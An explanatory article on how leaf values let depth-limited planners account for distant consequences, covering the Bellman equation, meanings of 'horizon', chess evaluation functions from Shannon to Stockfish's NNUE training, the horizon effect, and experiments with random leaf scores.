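# Leaf values in depth-limited planners: how far ahead a planner with a short search really looks

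## How a planner that stops looking can still count later consequences

In artificial intelligence and control engineering, a planner is a system that chooses an action by simulating possible futures and comparing them. For example, a chess program tries out moves and replies, and a robot's controller runs candidate pushes through a physics model before the arm moves. Few planners can simulate all the way to the end of a task, because the number of possible continuations multiplies with every step, and some tasks, such as keeping a power grid stable, have no end. Most planners are therefore depth-limited, which means they simulate a set number of steps, then give each state where they stopped a number that represents everything that may follow it.

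The states where the simulation stops are its leaves, the number assigned to each leaf is its leaf value, and the search depth is how many steps are simulated. A learned function that supplies leaf values is called a critic. In *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, Plaat (2026) traces the use of leaf values in search to a 1952 paper in which Alan Turing combined look-ahead with a function for scoring positions. Deep Blue, which beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, also combined the two.

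Whether a cap on search depth makes a planner short-sighted depends almost entirely on what its leaf value predicts. A planner that simulates three steps can still account for what happens at step four if its leaf value predicts consequences beyond the search.

### States, rewards and values

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step, the planner takes an action in the current state, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state. The probabilities of each reward and next state depend only on the current state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (the study of systems that learn from reward), gives the example of a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The state is the robot's battery charge, high or low. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring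 one, or, when the charge is low, go back and recharge. It receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 each time its battery dies and someone has to rescue it. Searching on a low battery may therefore earn a reward now but lead to a larger penalty later.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly with some chance in it. The return is the total reward from a given moment on. In a chess game the return can be a plain sum, since the only reward comes at the end: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. In a task that never ends a plain sum can grow without limit, so researchers shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

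return = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + γ³ r₄ + …

With a discount factor of γ, the reward at step t has weight γ^(t−1). A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. People often quote this sum as the time scale of the task.

A value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy, and the optimal value function gives it under the best policy. Either one summarizes a long stretch of future rewards in a single number for the current state, which a planner can look up without simulating that future.

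### What a depth-limited planner maximises

Write d for the search depth and L(s) for the leaf value of state s. The planner looks for the actions that maximise the expected value of

r₁ + γ r₂ + … + γ^(d−1) r_d + γ^d L(s_d)

This objective adds up d simulated rewards and then the leaf value, which is discounted for the d steps between it and the present. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018) uses it for simulated humanoids and robot hands, and *Planning with a Receding Horizon for Manipulation in Clutter* (Bejjani, Papallas and colleagues, 2018) uses a close variant for a robot that pushes objects across a crowded surface. Control engineers minimise costs instead of maximising rewards, and call the last term the terminal cost. In *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, Bertsekas (2024) compared the control engineers' design with AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go,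 and found the two architectures very similar. Both optimise over a limited window and add an estimate of what comes after.

If L is zero everywhere, only the d simulated rewards remain. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) treats the plain fixed-horizon planner as this special case. Zero is still an estimate, and often a bad one, because it assumes that nothing after the leaf matters. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* calls fixed-horizon planning a local method unless a value function brings in information from further away.

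In control and robotics, the planner commonly carries out only the first action of its plan, observes the new state and plans again. Replanning moves the search window forward one step at a time, but this doesn't make up for a short window when choices are irreversible. Suppose a planner has zero leaf values and a depth of 3, and a wrong turn at step 1 brings a penalty at step 8. The penalty enters the window only after the planner has taken five actions, when it may be too late to undo the wrong turn.

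### With exact leaf values, one step is enough

Write V(s) for the optimal value of state s. It satisfies a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

V(s) = the maximum over actions of the expected value of [ r + γ V(s′) ]

Here r is the next reward and s′ is the next state. The best return from the current state is the immediate reward from the best action plus the discounted best return from the next state.

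Now give a planner of depth one exact leaf values, so that L = V. For each action it computes the expected value of r + γV(s′), and it picks the action with the largest total. But that is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, term for term. The chosen action is therefore optimal over the whole future, although the simulation covered a single step. (The argument needs γ below 1, or a task that is sure to end.)

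A second step of search would replace V(s′) with the maximum over next actions of r′ + γV(s″), which by the same equation equals V(s′). The totals and the chosen action therefore stay the same however many steps are added. Bertsekas treats a search of several steps as a one-step search whose leaf function is the solution of a shorter planning problem. Bejjani and colleagues describe the two extremes of the search horizon. With an infinite horizon, the value function plays no part. With a horizon of zero, the robot takes the action with the highest value, so its behaviour depends entirely on the value function and is optimal if that function is.

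The rewards, the discount factor γ and the quantity that the leaf value estimates together determine the planner's goal, and search depth does not change it. Searching deeper reduces the effect of errors in the leaf value. A search to depth d replaces part of the estimate with simulated rewards and moves the rest further into the future, where its error is weighted by γ^d, the factor that drives the formal error bounds for inexact leaf values.

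Recent results from backgammon fit this account. *PureTD* (2026) describes a program trained to play without any search and reports how it performed when look-ahead was added. Its score on a standard error measure, where lower is better, fell from 0.80 with no look-ahead to 0.40 at one ply (one player's turn) and 0.29 at two. The program made fewer mistakes even though the critic and what it was predicting stayed the same.

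The critic's quality still matters when the search goes deeper. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) compares AlphaZero's value estimates with more accurate ones from another training method, in two games. In a plain look-ahead search, extra depth improved play with either set of estimates, but play with the more accurate set stayed markedly stronger. The experimenters also kept AlphaZero's move-suggesting network fixed and replaced only its value estimates with the more accurate ones, which lowered the error rate at every search budget they tried.

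Bertsekas reports a seemingly contrary view, that long look-ahead is the main reason modern chess programs succeed and that the trained evaluator contributes less. That may well be right about playing strength, in the sense of how many errors a program makes, but it doesn't settle how distant a consequence can be and still count. Even a long chess search stops far short of checkmate in most middlegame positions, so the program still needs a leaf value to account for the rest of the game.

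Searching deeper can also do harm if the simulator is inaccurate. *Q-Learning With World Models* (2026) tests planners that learn their world model from data. A depth of 2 generally gave the largest gain. Planners with a depth of 1 improved more slowly, perhaps because they don't look far enough ahead to tell candidate actions apart, while longer simulations make the model's predictions less reliable.

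### Three meanings of "horizon"

The word "horizon" refers to several quantities in this literature, and mixing them up causes a good deal of confusion. Search depth is the number of steps the planner simulates. The value horizon is how far ahead a consequence can be and still affect the planner's choice, through either the simulated rewards or the leaf value. A third quantity is the period over which the planner optimises its choices, which normally ends at the leaf. The leaf value, which the critic estimates, depends on an assumption about what chooses the actions after that, which could be the policy that produced the training data, a simple fixed rule, or an ideal player.

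Rollout, in Bertsekas's sense, shows the difference between search depth and value horizon. The leaf value is the cost of continuing from the leaf with a fixed base policy. The value horizon therefore extends as far as the base policy runs, possibly forever, while the planner optimises only its own d steps. If the base policy is poor, a distant opportunity that takes skill to exploit will add little to the leaf value, because the estimate assumes the base policy will miss it, not because it is distant.

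When the leaf values are zero, the value horizon is d steps, the same as the search depth. This is the only case where the search depth correctly measures how far ahead the planner counts consequences.

De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, study a value function that predicts only the rewards of the next h steps. Its value at horizon zero is zero. If a planner searches d steps and uses this function at the leaves, its value horizon becomes d + h steps, so it counts rewards up to and including step d + h and ignores any that come later.

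An ordinary discounted value function counts rewards however late they arrive. A reward that arrives k steps after the leaf has weight γ^(k−1) in the leaf value. The planner multiplies the leaf value by γ^d, where d is the search depth, so the reward's weight becomes γ^(d+k−1), the same as if the planner had simulated it. A reward at step t therefore has weight γ^(t−1), and the time scale is 1/(1 − γ), whatever the search depth. With γ at 0.9, the first ten steps hold about 65% of the total weight for planners of depth 3 and depth 30 alike. In a game without discounting, every weight is 1 and the value horizon is the whole game.

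If the fixed horizon h is long enough, the h-step value comes close to the full discounted value. De Asis and colleagues bound the difference at γ^h R/(1 − γ) when no reward exceeds R in size. With γ = 0.9, R = 1 and h = 50, that is about 0.05, while the full value can reach 10.

### A choice between 1 now and 10 later

Suppose a planner with a search depth of 3 must choose once between two options. Option A gives a reward of 1 at step 1 and nothing afterwards. Option B gives no reward until step 8, when it gives 10. Assume the critic's estimates are accurate, so that only the kind of leaf value varies.

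| Leaf value | Worth of A | Worth of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 0 | A |
| Next 4 rewards, undiscounted | 1 | 0 | A |
| Next 5 rewards, undiscounted | 1 | 10 | B |
| All later rewards, γ = 0.9 | 1 | 4.78 | B |
| All later rewards, γ = 0.7 | 1 | 0.82 | A |

The planner never simulates the payment of 10 in any of these rows. With h = 4, the value horizon is 7 steps, which is too short to include the payment, so B looks worthless. With h = 5, the leaf values include the payment, and the planner chooses B instead.

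In the γ = 0.9 row, the payment is the fifth reward after the leaf, so the leaf value is 10 × 0.9⁴ = 6.56. Multiplying by 0.9³ for the three simulated steps gives 4.78. A planner of depth 1 would also get 4.78, by multiplying a leaf value of 5.31 by 0.9, and so would a planner of depth 6, by multiplying a leaf value of 9 by 0.9⁶.

If the planner in the γ = 0.7 row searched to depth 8, it would simulate the payment of 10 in full. B would still be worth only 10 × 0.7⁷ = 0.82, so the planner would still choose A. It switches to B only when γ rises above about 0.72, whatever the search depth, which means a shallow planner can be more far-sighted than a deep one.

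Depth does change the answer in a variation of this example. Suppose γ is again 0.9 and B yields its reward of 10 only if the planner makes the right move at step 5, but the critic learned from a policy that makes this move one time in ten. At depth 3, the leaf value is a tenth of what it was, so B is worth 0.48 and the planner chooses A. At depth 5, the search finds the right move, so B is worth 4.78 again and the planner chooses B. The discounting, and therefore the value horizon, is the same in both cases. The extra depth let the planner optimise its own choices over more steps, and a critic trained on a better policy would have had the same effect at depth 3.

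### Where the leaf value enters a game search

Minimax is the older of two families of search that recur in this subject. The program builds a tree of its own moves and the opponent's replies down to some depth and scores the positions at the bottom, called leaves. It then passes the scores upward, taking the highest score on its own turns and the lowest on the opponent's. The number that reaches the top is the unaltered score of one leaf, the position that play reaches if both sides follow those scores. In chess and Go, reward comes only at the end of the game, so if the search stops earlier, the simulated rewards in the objective are all zero and the choice depends entirely on the leaf values. Alpha-beta search, the form that chess programs made standard, reaches the same answer while skipping branches that cannot affect it.

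Monte Carlo tree search, which dates from 2006, grows its tree unevenly. On each pass, the program follows a path of moves from the current position, favouring moves that have done well so far but sometimes choosing ones it has rarely tried. At the edge of the tree, it adds a new position, obtains a value for it, and averages that value into the record of every move on the path. After thousands of passes, it may play the move it tried most often.

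The program assigns a leaf value when it adds a new position to the tree. In the original form of the method, it gets this value from a rollout, in which it plays the game out from that position with a quick or even random policy and records who won. The tree may be only a few moves deep, but each rollout runs to the end of the game, so the value horizon is the full game. The value depends on the assumed policy, however, and a random player's results are a noisy and often misleading guide to what good players would achieve. Programs in the line of AlphaGo, which defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, train a network to supply the value. *V-VLAPS* (2026), which applies the method to robots that act on camera images and written instructions, describes the network's value as a way to judge leaves without long rollouts.

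Plaat sorts the methods by how they evaluate a leaf and how they combine the results. Alpha-beta scores leaves with a hand-written rule of thumb and combines the scores by minimax. Monte Carlo tree search evaluates leaves by sampling and averages the results. Programs that learn by playing against themselves also average, but they get their scores from a network that generalises from earlier games.

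### Learning a long-range value from short-range data

The most direct way to train a critic is to wait until an episode ends and fit the estimate for each state to the return that followed. A critic trained this way is outcome-trained. The alternative, bootstrapping, trains a value estimate partly on the estimate for a later state. In its simplest form, the learner observes one reward r and the next state s′, then moves the estimate for the present state a fraction of the way towards the target r + γ × (current estimate for s′).

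A critic that learns from one real reward at a time can still predict more than one step ahead, because the estimate for s′ already covers everything after s′. Option B shows how this works when every estimate starts at zero, γ is 0.9, and each update goes all the way to its target. The learner runs through B's eight steps repeatedly, updating each state as it leaves it. The first pass changes only the estimate for the state just before the payment, raising it to 10. The second pass raises the estimate for the state before that to 9. Each later pass reaches one state further back, giving 8.1, then 7.29, and on the fifth pass 6.56 for the state three steps in, which is the leaf of the depth-3 planner.

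Through the first four passes, that leaf still has a value of zero, and the planner takes A. A planner that uses a partly trained bootstrapped critic can therefore have a much shorter reach than its discount factor suggests. An outcome-trained critic would have set the leaf to 6.56 after a single run. In less tidy tasks, though, its targets are noisier, because each final outcome also reflects luck and every later decision. Many learning methods combine the two approaches by adding up several real rewards before using an estimate. With five real rewards in the target, one pass through option B would have been enough.

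## Chess evaluation functions, from hand-written rules to trained networks

Chess programs relied on leaf values for decades before anyone could train them well. Chess programmers call the function that supplies these values an evaluation function. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, described one in detail two years before the Turing paper that Plaat credits with the idea.

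Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, began with the function he would have liked to have. Chess has no dice and no hidden information, and every game must end, so each position is a forced win for White, a forced win for Black, or a draw with correct play. An exact evaluation would return +1, −1 or 0, and a program that had it could play perfectly while looking one move ahead. The game of Nim has such a function, and engineers had already built a machine that used it. For chess, Shannon put the number of variations from the starting position at about 10^120, far too many to work backwards from. He offered an approximation instead. It gives each feature of the position a weight, adds up the total for White and subtracts the total for Black:

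| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| King | 200 |
| Queen | 9 |
| Rook | 5 |
| Bishop or knight | 3 |
| Pawn | 1 |
| Penalty for a doubled, backward or isolated pawn | −0.5 |
| Mobility, for each legal move available | 0.1 |

Doubled, backward and isolated pawns lose points because other pawns have trouble defending them. The formula handles checkmate by giving the king a weight of 200, more than everything else combined. If White is a rook ahead but has two isolated pawns and ten fewer legal moves than Black, the score is 5 − 1 − 1 = 3.

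### What a count of pieces predicts

A rook is valuable because of what its owner can usually do with it later, such as attack weak pawns or help a pawn promote. The rules of chess give no reward for simply owning one. A king and rook can force checkmate against a bare king, but that checkmate may be fifty moves away when a program wins the rook. The rook's value of 5 in the formula summarizes the experience of many games, so it is a forecast of how the game will go. Shannon wrote that such principles have only "a kind of statistical validity" and that each probably has counterexamples.

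He also argued that the evaluation should cover advantages that last longer than the variations the program calculates, such as extra material, a sound pawn structure or a rook on an open file. He left out forks and discovered checks because the search deals with them better by trying the moves.

The scale depends on who will play the rest of the game. Between perfect players, any winning advantage is as good as mate in one, so an exact evaluation needs only three values. Shannon wanted a graded scale because, in practice, a player who is a queen ahead wins easily and a player who is a pawn ahead may struggle. His leaf value therefore assumes that fallible players will finish the game. Its value horizon is the whole game, even in a program that searches three moves, but the forecast is crude because two positions with the same counts get the same score, however different their futures are.

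### A trapped bishop

A depth-limited search can go wrong with this kind of leaf value, as a small example shows. White has a king on g1, a bishop on a7 and pawns on b2, c2, f5 and g4. Black has a king on g7, a rook on a8 and pawns on b6 and c7. (Letters run from left to right across the board, and numbers go up from White's side.) Each side has 7 points of material, and it is White's turn.

The black rook attacks the bishop, which has no safe square. If the bishop goes to b8, the rook takes it, and if it captures the pawn on b6, the other black pawn recaptures. White's best move is to take the b6 pawn, which at least gains a pawn for the bishop. The table gives the scores a program would find if it stopped after one ply or after two.

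| White's move | Score after one ply | Black's best reply | Score after two plies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop takes pawn on b6 | +1 | Pawn takes bishop | −2 |
| Pawn to f6, check | 0 | King takes pawn | −1 |
| Any other move | 0 | Rook takes bishop | −3 |

Searching two plies ahead, the program, playing White, pushes the pawn to f6. Black has to answer the check, so the search stops before the rook can take the bishop, and White appears to lose only a pawn. After the king takes the pawn, the program searches again and finds another check, pawn to g5, which also appears to lose only a pawn. The king takes that one too. White has no more checks and gives up the bishop for the b6 pawn. White loses 4 points in total, but would have lost only 2 by taking on b6 at once.

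Hans Berliner named this failure the horizon effect in 1973. A program gives something away to push an unavoidable loss past its search depth, where the loss drops out of its calculation. Berliner also described the reverse, in which the program takes a gain too early, even though the opponent could not have prevented it and waiting would have made it larger. The horizon effect was one reason alpha-beta search did poorly in Go. Stones that are certain to be lost can take many moves to capture, so a shallow search keeps finding moves that appear to save them.

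Searching deeper helps less than one might expect. In the bishop position, a four-ply search is long enough to include both pawn sacrifices, which together lose 2 points, so it scores them level with the correct capture on b6. A one-ply search picks the correct capture, but only because it stops before Black recaptures and counts a pawn as won.

A better leaf value would also solve the problem. If the evaluation deducted 2 points for a piece that is attacked, undefended and unable to escape, the position after the first sacrifice would score −3 instead of −1, and a two-ply program would capture on b6. The horizon effect, usually described as a limit on search depth, also requires a leaf value that omits the threat.

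### Waiting until the captures are over

Shannon warned that his evaluation formula made sense only in quiescent positions, where no exchange is in progress. If White has just taken a queen and Black is about to take one back, a count of the pieces puts White a queen ahead, but only until Black recaptures. Shannon proposed to keep searching until the position settles. His test marks a position as unsettled if, for instance, a piece is under attack by a less valuable piece or has more attackers than defenders. The program would follow each variation for at least two moves and at most about ten, and would evaluate the position once the test no longer marked it as unsettled.

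Programmers call this quiescence search. The program usually searches to its normal depth and then continues with only captures, or with captures and some checks. At each turn, the side to move may also decline to capture and keep the current score. When no capture improves the score for the side to move, the program evaluates the position.

In the bishop position, quiescence search corrects the +1 in the first row of the table. After the bishop takes on b6, Black can still make a capture, so the program searches that move, finds no further captures and returns −2.

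The same method doesn't correct the −1 in the second row. After the black king takes the pawn on f6, White's only capture is the one on b6. White doesn't make it, so the score stays at −1 even though the bishop will still be lost. Shannon's broader test would cover this case, since the bishop has one attacker and no defender, but searching on from every such position takes much more time. Quiescence search therefore reduces the horizon effect but doesn't remove it.

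### Where the weights came from

Shannon's weights of 0.5 for weak pawns and 0.1 for mobility were rough estimates. He thought experiments should settle the weights, and he imagined a second program that would adjust them according to the results of games. For most of the next half-century, programmers and chess experts chose the weights by hand.

Stockfish, a free chess program developed by volunteers, took hand-tuning about as far as it has gone. Its help page *Syzygy tablebases*, which also covers evaluation, explains that experts wrote the terms of the evaluation and that the project tested and tuned them on Fishtest, its system for playing large numbers of test games. The project kept or rejected changes based on the results of complete games, so the weights indirectly reflected how games ended. The evaluation was still not outcome-trained in the usual sense, because nobody fitted the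 weights directly to game results.

In the 1950s Arthur Samuel wrote a checkers program that learned its evaluation weights by playing against itself and reducing the difference between successive scores. *Temporal Difference Learning in Complex Domains* (Smith, 2000) points out that this procedure never used the actual result of a game. An evaluation that gave every position the same score would reduce those differences to zero without predicting anything. To prevent this, Samuel fixed the weight for being ahead in pieces at a large positive value, which tied the scores to something that correlates with winning.

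Smith's own method, developed with Don Beal, ties the scores to the result instead. It is a form of temporal-difference learning, the family of methods that correct each prediction by comparing it with the next one. The program first turns an evaluation v into a predicted probability of winning:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−v))

With v measured in pawns, for illustration, an extra pawn in a level position raises P from 0.50 to 0.73. When the player is already five pawns ahead, another pawn raises it only from 0.993 to 0.998. After each move, the program changes its weights by

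Δw = α (Pₜ₊₁ − Pₜ) × (∇P₁ ρ^(t−1) + … + ∇Pₜ₋₁ ρ + ∇Pₜ)

Here α sets the step size, and ∇P lists how strongly each weight affects a prediction. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, gives older predictions a smaller share of the correction. (Researchers write it as λ, but Stockfish's developers use that letter for something else.) At the end of the game, the actual result (1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw, 0 for a loss) replaces the last prediction.

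Suppose the program is a rook ahead just before the end and predicts 0.7. If it wins, the difference of +0.3 pushes the rook's weight up, and if it loses, −0.7 pushes it down. Ignoring draws, these pushes cancel when the program wins seven in ten such positions, which is when the prediction is right. The program then adjusts its predictions for earlier positions toward its later predictions, as in the option B example.

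The program takes each prediction from the position at the end of the best line its search finds, rather than from the position on the board. It therefore trains its evaluation on leaf positions, the kind it evaluates during search.

The program learned its piece values without expert games or a skilled opponent, yet it played at least as well with them as with the textbook values of 1, 3, 3, 5 and 9. The method also worked in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess that has no agreed set of piece values. Learning did not require deep searches. However, Smith reports that learning failed when play was entirely random, which fits the idea that a piece's value depends on how players use it.

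### Stockfish's network and its training target

In August 2020 Stockfish adopted a neural network for its evaluation. The design, NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), came from shogi programs. A typical move changes only one or two pieces, so the program recomputes only the affected parts of the network. This makes the network fast enough for an alpha-beta search that needs millions of leaf values. According to Stockfish's announcement, the first networks were trained on the evaluations of millions of positions at moderate search depth. They therefore learned to predict in one step the value a search would have returned.

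The project's training program can also use the result of the game that each position came from. It converts the search score to an expected result between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

target = λ × (expected result from the search score) + (1 − λ) × (actual game result)

At λ = 1 the network learns only from search scores, and at λ = 0 only from game results, as AlphaZero's network does. If the search score implies an expected result of 0.60 and the player loses, the target is 0.60 at λ = 1 and 0.42 at λ = 0.7. If the player wins, the target at λ = 0.7 is 0.72. Single results are noisy, but the luck largely averages out over billions of positions.

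A network trained with λ = 1 learns only from search scores, not game results, but its evaluation can still reach far ahead because the search that produced those scores used leaf values too. If a search of d plies has leaf values that reach h plies further, a new network that learns to match its score covers d + h plies without searching. When that network supplies the leaf values for another d-ply search, the total becomes 2d + h. A contributor to the forum thread *On the design of NNUE and possible ML approaches for evaluation* describes this cycle as a way to make each evaluation better than the one before. The cycle is a form of bootstrapping with a whole search between one estimate and the next. If the first evaluation already forecasts the rest of the game, as a count of pieces does, later networks inherit its long value horizon through the search scores.

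Networks trained on search scores also learn the mistakes of the evaluation behind those scores. Chess players call a position a fortress when one side is behind in material but has a defence that the other side can never break. An evaluation that mostly counts material will score it as nearly won for the stronger side. A deeper search gives a similar score, because nothing changes however many moves are played, and a network trained on that score repeats the error. Only the game result, a draw, counters it. If the search score implies 0.90 and a draw counts as 0.5, giving the search score a weight of λ = 0.7 and the result the remaining 0.3 lowers the training target to 0.78.

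### The current recipe

Stockfish's developers vary λ during training. *Dev Builds » 20230922-1726* (Xu, 2023) describes a September 2023 network trained in six stages, the first with λ = 1 throughout and the second ending at 0.75. *Dev Builds » 20240217-1611* (Xu, 2024) gives a later schedule in which λ falls from 1.0 to 0.7 over 1,000 passes. The developers kept the network from pass 819, when λ was about 0.75, so the game result made up roughly a quarter of the target. The same recipe raised the penalty by 15% whenever the network's prediction was too high. Its leaf values are therefore deliberately a little pessimistic, because the aim is to win games rather than to forecast them as accurately as possible.

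Most of the scores used to train Stockfish's network no longer come from Stockfish's own searches. Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (2021) announced that Stockfish switched in June 2021 to a network trained on data from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. According to McMonigle in *NNUE training set generation*, Leela supplied the target scores for most of the positions used to train Stockfish 14's network. Another participant in that discussion describes a further set of training positions, chosen because the immediate evaluation and the search score disagreed.

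Stockfish's reliance on Leela has grown since then. The training behind Stockfish 18 drew on over 100 billion positions with Leela's evaluations, and Stockfish's release notes describe standard recipes that chain several training stages together. Stockfish 19 followed on 5 September 2026 (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802*, 2026). According to Stockfish, the developers trained it on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored with a strong Leela network. The "search score" in the formula therefore now comes largely from another critic, and because that critic belongs to a family of programs that learn from finished games, even the λ = 1 part of the target carries information about how games end.

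Neither set of release notes gives a value for λ, which may have changed since 2024. The project keeps its network settings in public recipe files, and *Dev Builds » 20251130-2058* (VandeVondele, 2025) links to the one for a main network from November 2025.

### How much the better leaf values were worth

When Stockfish first adopted NNUE, the developers played it against the same program with the hand-written evaluation. They measured the difference in Elo points, the rating scale used in chess:

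| Test | Games | Gain from NNUE |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds per player plus 0.1 per move, 1 processor thread | 60,000 | 92.8 ± 2.1 Elo |
| 20 seconds per player plus 0.2 per move, 8 processor threads | 40,000 | 89.5 ± 2.0 Elo |

In the first test, the network version won 24,193 games, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, scoring about 63% of the points. Networks improved quickly after that. According to Stockfish's help page, the hand-written evaluation was about 250 Elo weaker than the networks that replaced it, a gap at which the stronger side would expect to score about 81% of the points. The developers deleted the hand-written evaluation from the code in August 2023, and Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without it.

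The network achieved this while searching less, because it takes longer to compute than the old formula. According to the help page, it typically searches roughly half as many positions per second. Both versions had the same time on the clock, so the measured gain already includes the effect of the lost speed. The hand-written evaluation was already a forecast of the whole game, and the simplest reading is that the network makes the same kind of forecast more accurately. The gain doesn't show that the network looks further into the future.

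The balance between speed and accuracy still depends on how much time the program has. *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (tony, 2026) reports that a network update from August 2026 made the evaluation better but somewhat slower. At short time limits, the new network failed a test meant to show that it was no weaker than its predecessor. It passed when the testers limited the number of positions searched instead of the time, so that its slower speed didn't matter. It also passed at the two longest time limits, and the developers adopted it.

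## Chess search with random or empty leaf values

Every chess program described so far has leaf values that contain some knowledge of chess, even if only the value of a rook. A programmer can remove that knowledge by giving every leaf the same score or by giving each leaf a random one. A search with random leaves beats a search with constant leaves, even though neither kind of score depends on the position, and the advantage grows with depth.

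### When every leaf scores zero

Suppose a program scores a win as +1, a loss as −1, and both draws and unfinished positions at the depth limit as 0. Minimax then gives a move +1 if the program can force checkmate within its search depth, −1 if the opponent can, and 0 otherwise. Moves that score 0 tie, so the program has to choose among them in some other way, such as at random.

In the trapped-bishop position, a two-ply search of this kind gives every white move a score of 0, because none of them leads to checkmate within two plies. Taking the pawn on b6 gets the same score as throwing away the f-pawn or leaving the bishop to be captured.

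The program also plays winning endgames badly. A king and rook can force checkmate against a bare king in at most 16 moves, but a six-ply search finds the mate only when it is within three moves. Until then every move scores 0, so the program picks one at random. It may even give away the rook, since the resulting draw also scores 0.

The search distinguishes a forced draw from an unfinished game only if the leaves have a different score from a draw. With every leaf at +0.1, the program avoids a draw whenever it can keep the game going, and with every leaf at −0.1, it prefers a draw to playing on. The constant is therefore a guess about how unfinished games turn out, but it is the same guess for every position, so the value horizon is still only the search depth.

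### Beal and Smith's experiment

Beal and Smith (1994) replaced a chess program's evaluation with random numbers. At depth 1, the program assigns each legal move a random number and plays the move with the highest, so it plays at random. They found that strength rose rapidly as the search went deeper.

A deeper search also finds more checkmates, which would improve play whatever the leaves contained, so the experiment had to separate this effect from that of the leaf values. Levene and Fenner say in *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees*, a later mathematical analysis, that Beal and Smith scored finished games by the rules of chess and let the weaker player recognise them as far ahead as the stronger one could. Gerd Isenberg, writing from memory in the programmers' forum thread *random evaluation perturbation factor*, says the opponent searched to the same depth with every leaf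 at zero and otherwise chose its moves at random. The experiment ignored draws by repetition and the fifty-move rule.

The opponent was therefore the zero-leaf program described above. It lost badly, and by more at greater search depths. Both programs could detect the same checkmates, so the difference came from the random numbers.

### How random numbers reward having more moves

The highest of many random numbers tends to be larger than the highest of a few. If each leaf score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the highest of n scores averages n/(n + 1), which is 0.67 for two scores and 0.95 for twenty. The lowest averages 1/(n + 1).

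Suppose each leaf gets a uniform random score between 0 and 1, and White searches two plies to compare a check that leaves Black 3 legal replies with a quiet move that leaves 30. Black picks the reply with the lowest score, so the check is worth 0.25 on average and the quiet move 0.03. White prefers the quiet move only if the lowest of all 33 scores is among the 3 replies to the check, so White chooses the check ten times in eleven.

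At three plies, the score of a white move also depends on how many moves White will have after Black replies. The table gives the average score when Black has 3 or 30 replies and White then has 5 or 20 moves.

| | White then has 5 moves | White then has 20 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Black has 3 replies | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Black has 30 replies | 0.46 | 0.82 |

The program tends to choose moves that keep its own options open and limit the opponent's, although it has no instruction to value mobility, the chess term for freedom of movement. Levene and Fenner cite Dap Hartmann's analysis of grandmaster games, which found a strong correlation between a player's number of choices per move and the proportion of games won. Mobility also gives the program some reason to keep its pieces. A queen can have up to 27 moves, so losing it usually reduces White's choices far more than losing a pawn does.

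With constant leaves all of this disappears, because the highest of twenty zeros is the same as the highest of five.

Shannon's formula also rewarded mobility, but it counted the legal moves only in the position at the leaf. In *An Answer* (Kaindl and Beal, 1994), Don Beal pointed out that random leaves measure mobility at every level of the tree, and he guessed that in very deep searches they might do better than a move count at the leaves. He expected the effect in nearly all games that people like to play, but he qualified this for Go, where both players can choose from roughly the same empty points and the number falls steadily as the board fills. Mobility in Go is therefore a poor guide to who is ahead. Beal suggested adding captured stones to the random score, though he had not tried it.

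He also saw a use for the effect in machine learning. A program that starts with no knowledge of a game could still play somewhat sensibly in positions far from the end, as long as it searched.

### How strong is a program with random leaves?

Chess programmers who tried random evaluation got very different results. In *Questions for the Stockfish team*, a forum thread from 2010, Robert Hyatt reported that his program Crafty played at a rating of about 1800, the level of a good club player, with random whole numbers from 0 to 99 as its evaluation. Chan Rasjid, also on the thread, put his own rating at about 1400 and had a hard time against his random program. But when Daniel Shawul, another participant, tried random evaluation in his program Scorpio, it scored 7 points in 300 games against TSCP, a deliberately simple chess program. Scorpio gave away material and won only when it came across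 a checkmate its opponent had missed.

Both programs still recognised real checkmates, so neither result isolates the effect of the random leaves. Shawul suspected that zero leaves would do just as well or better. Another programmer proposed a match between zero leaves and random leaves, with tied moves in random order, which is close to Beal and Smith's earlier comparison. The two programs also searched differently, and some common search shortcuts rely on a meaningful evaluation. The size of the effect in a full-strength program remains uncertain, but the forum results don't overturn the controlled experiment.

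Hyatt's attempts to weaken Crafty fit the explanation. He reported that when he slowed the program from about two million positions per second to a few thousand, its play became ugly as the search grew shallower. He also reduced the number of different random scores. He saw no significant loss of skill until he got down to about 20 values, but with only a handful the play was horrible.

The effect weakens when there are few possible scores, because the top score becomes common. With five possible scores, a position with 10 moves has at least one move with the top score 89% of the time, and a position with 30 moves nearly always does, so the extra 20 moves add little. With one possible score, every leaf has the same value and the effect disappears.

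### What Levene and Fenner proved

Mark Levene and Trevor Fenner tried to explain Beal and Smith's result mathematically in *A partial analysis of minimaxing game trees with random leaf values* (1995). They showed that a two-ply chess search with random leaves is stronger than a one-ply search, assuming that a move is better the more it restricts the opponent's choice. They conjectured that the result extends to greater depths.

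Levene and Fenner's later analysis covers any depth. Each leaf receives a whole number from 1 to α, with every number equally likely. Finished games get random scores too, which removes any benefit from seeing checkmate. To simplify the mathematics, they assume that after a given first move, all positions at the same level of the tree have the same number of moves.

One white move dominates another if, at every later turn in the search, it gives Black at most as many choices as the other move does and White at least as many. Levene and Fenner proved that the search is at least as likely to choose the dominating move as the other, and strictly more likely if the numbers of choices differ at any turn.

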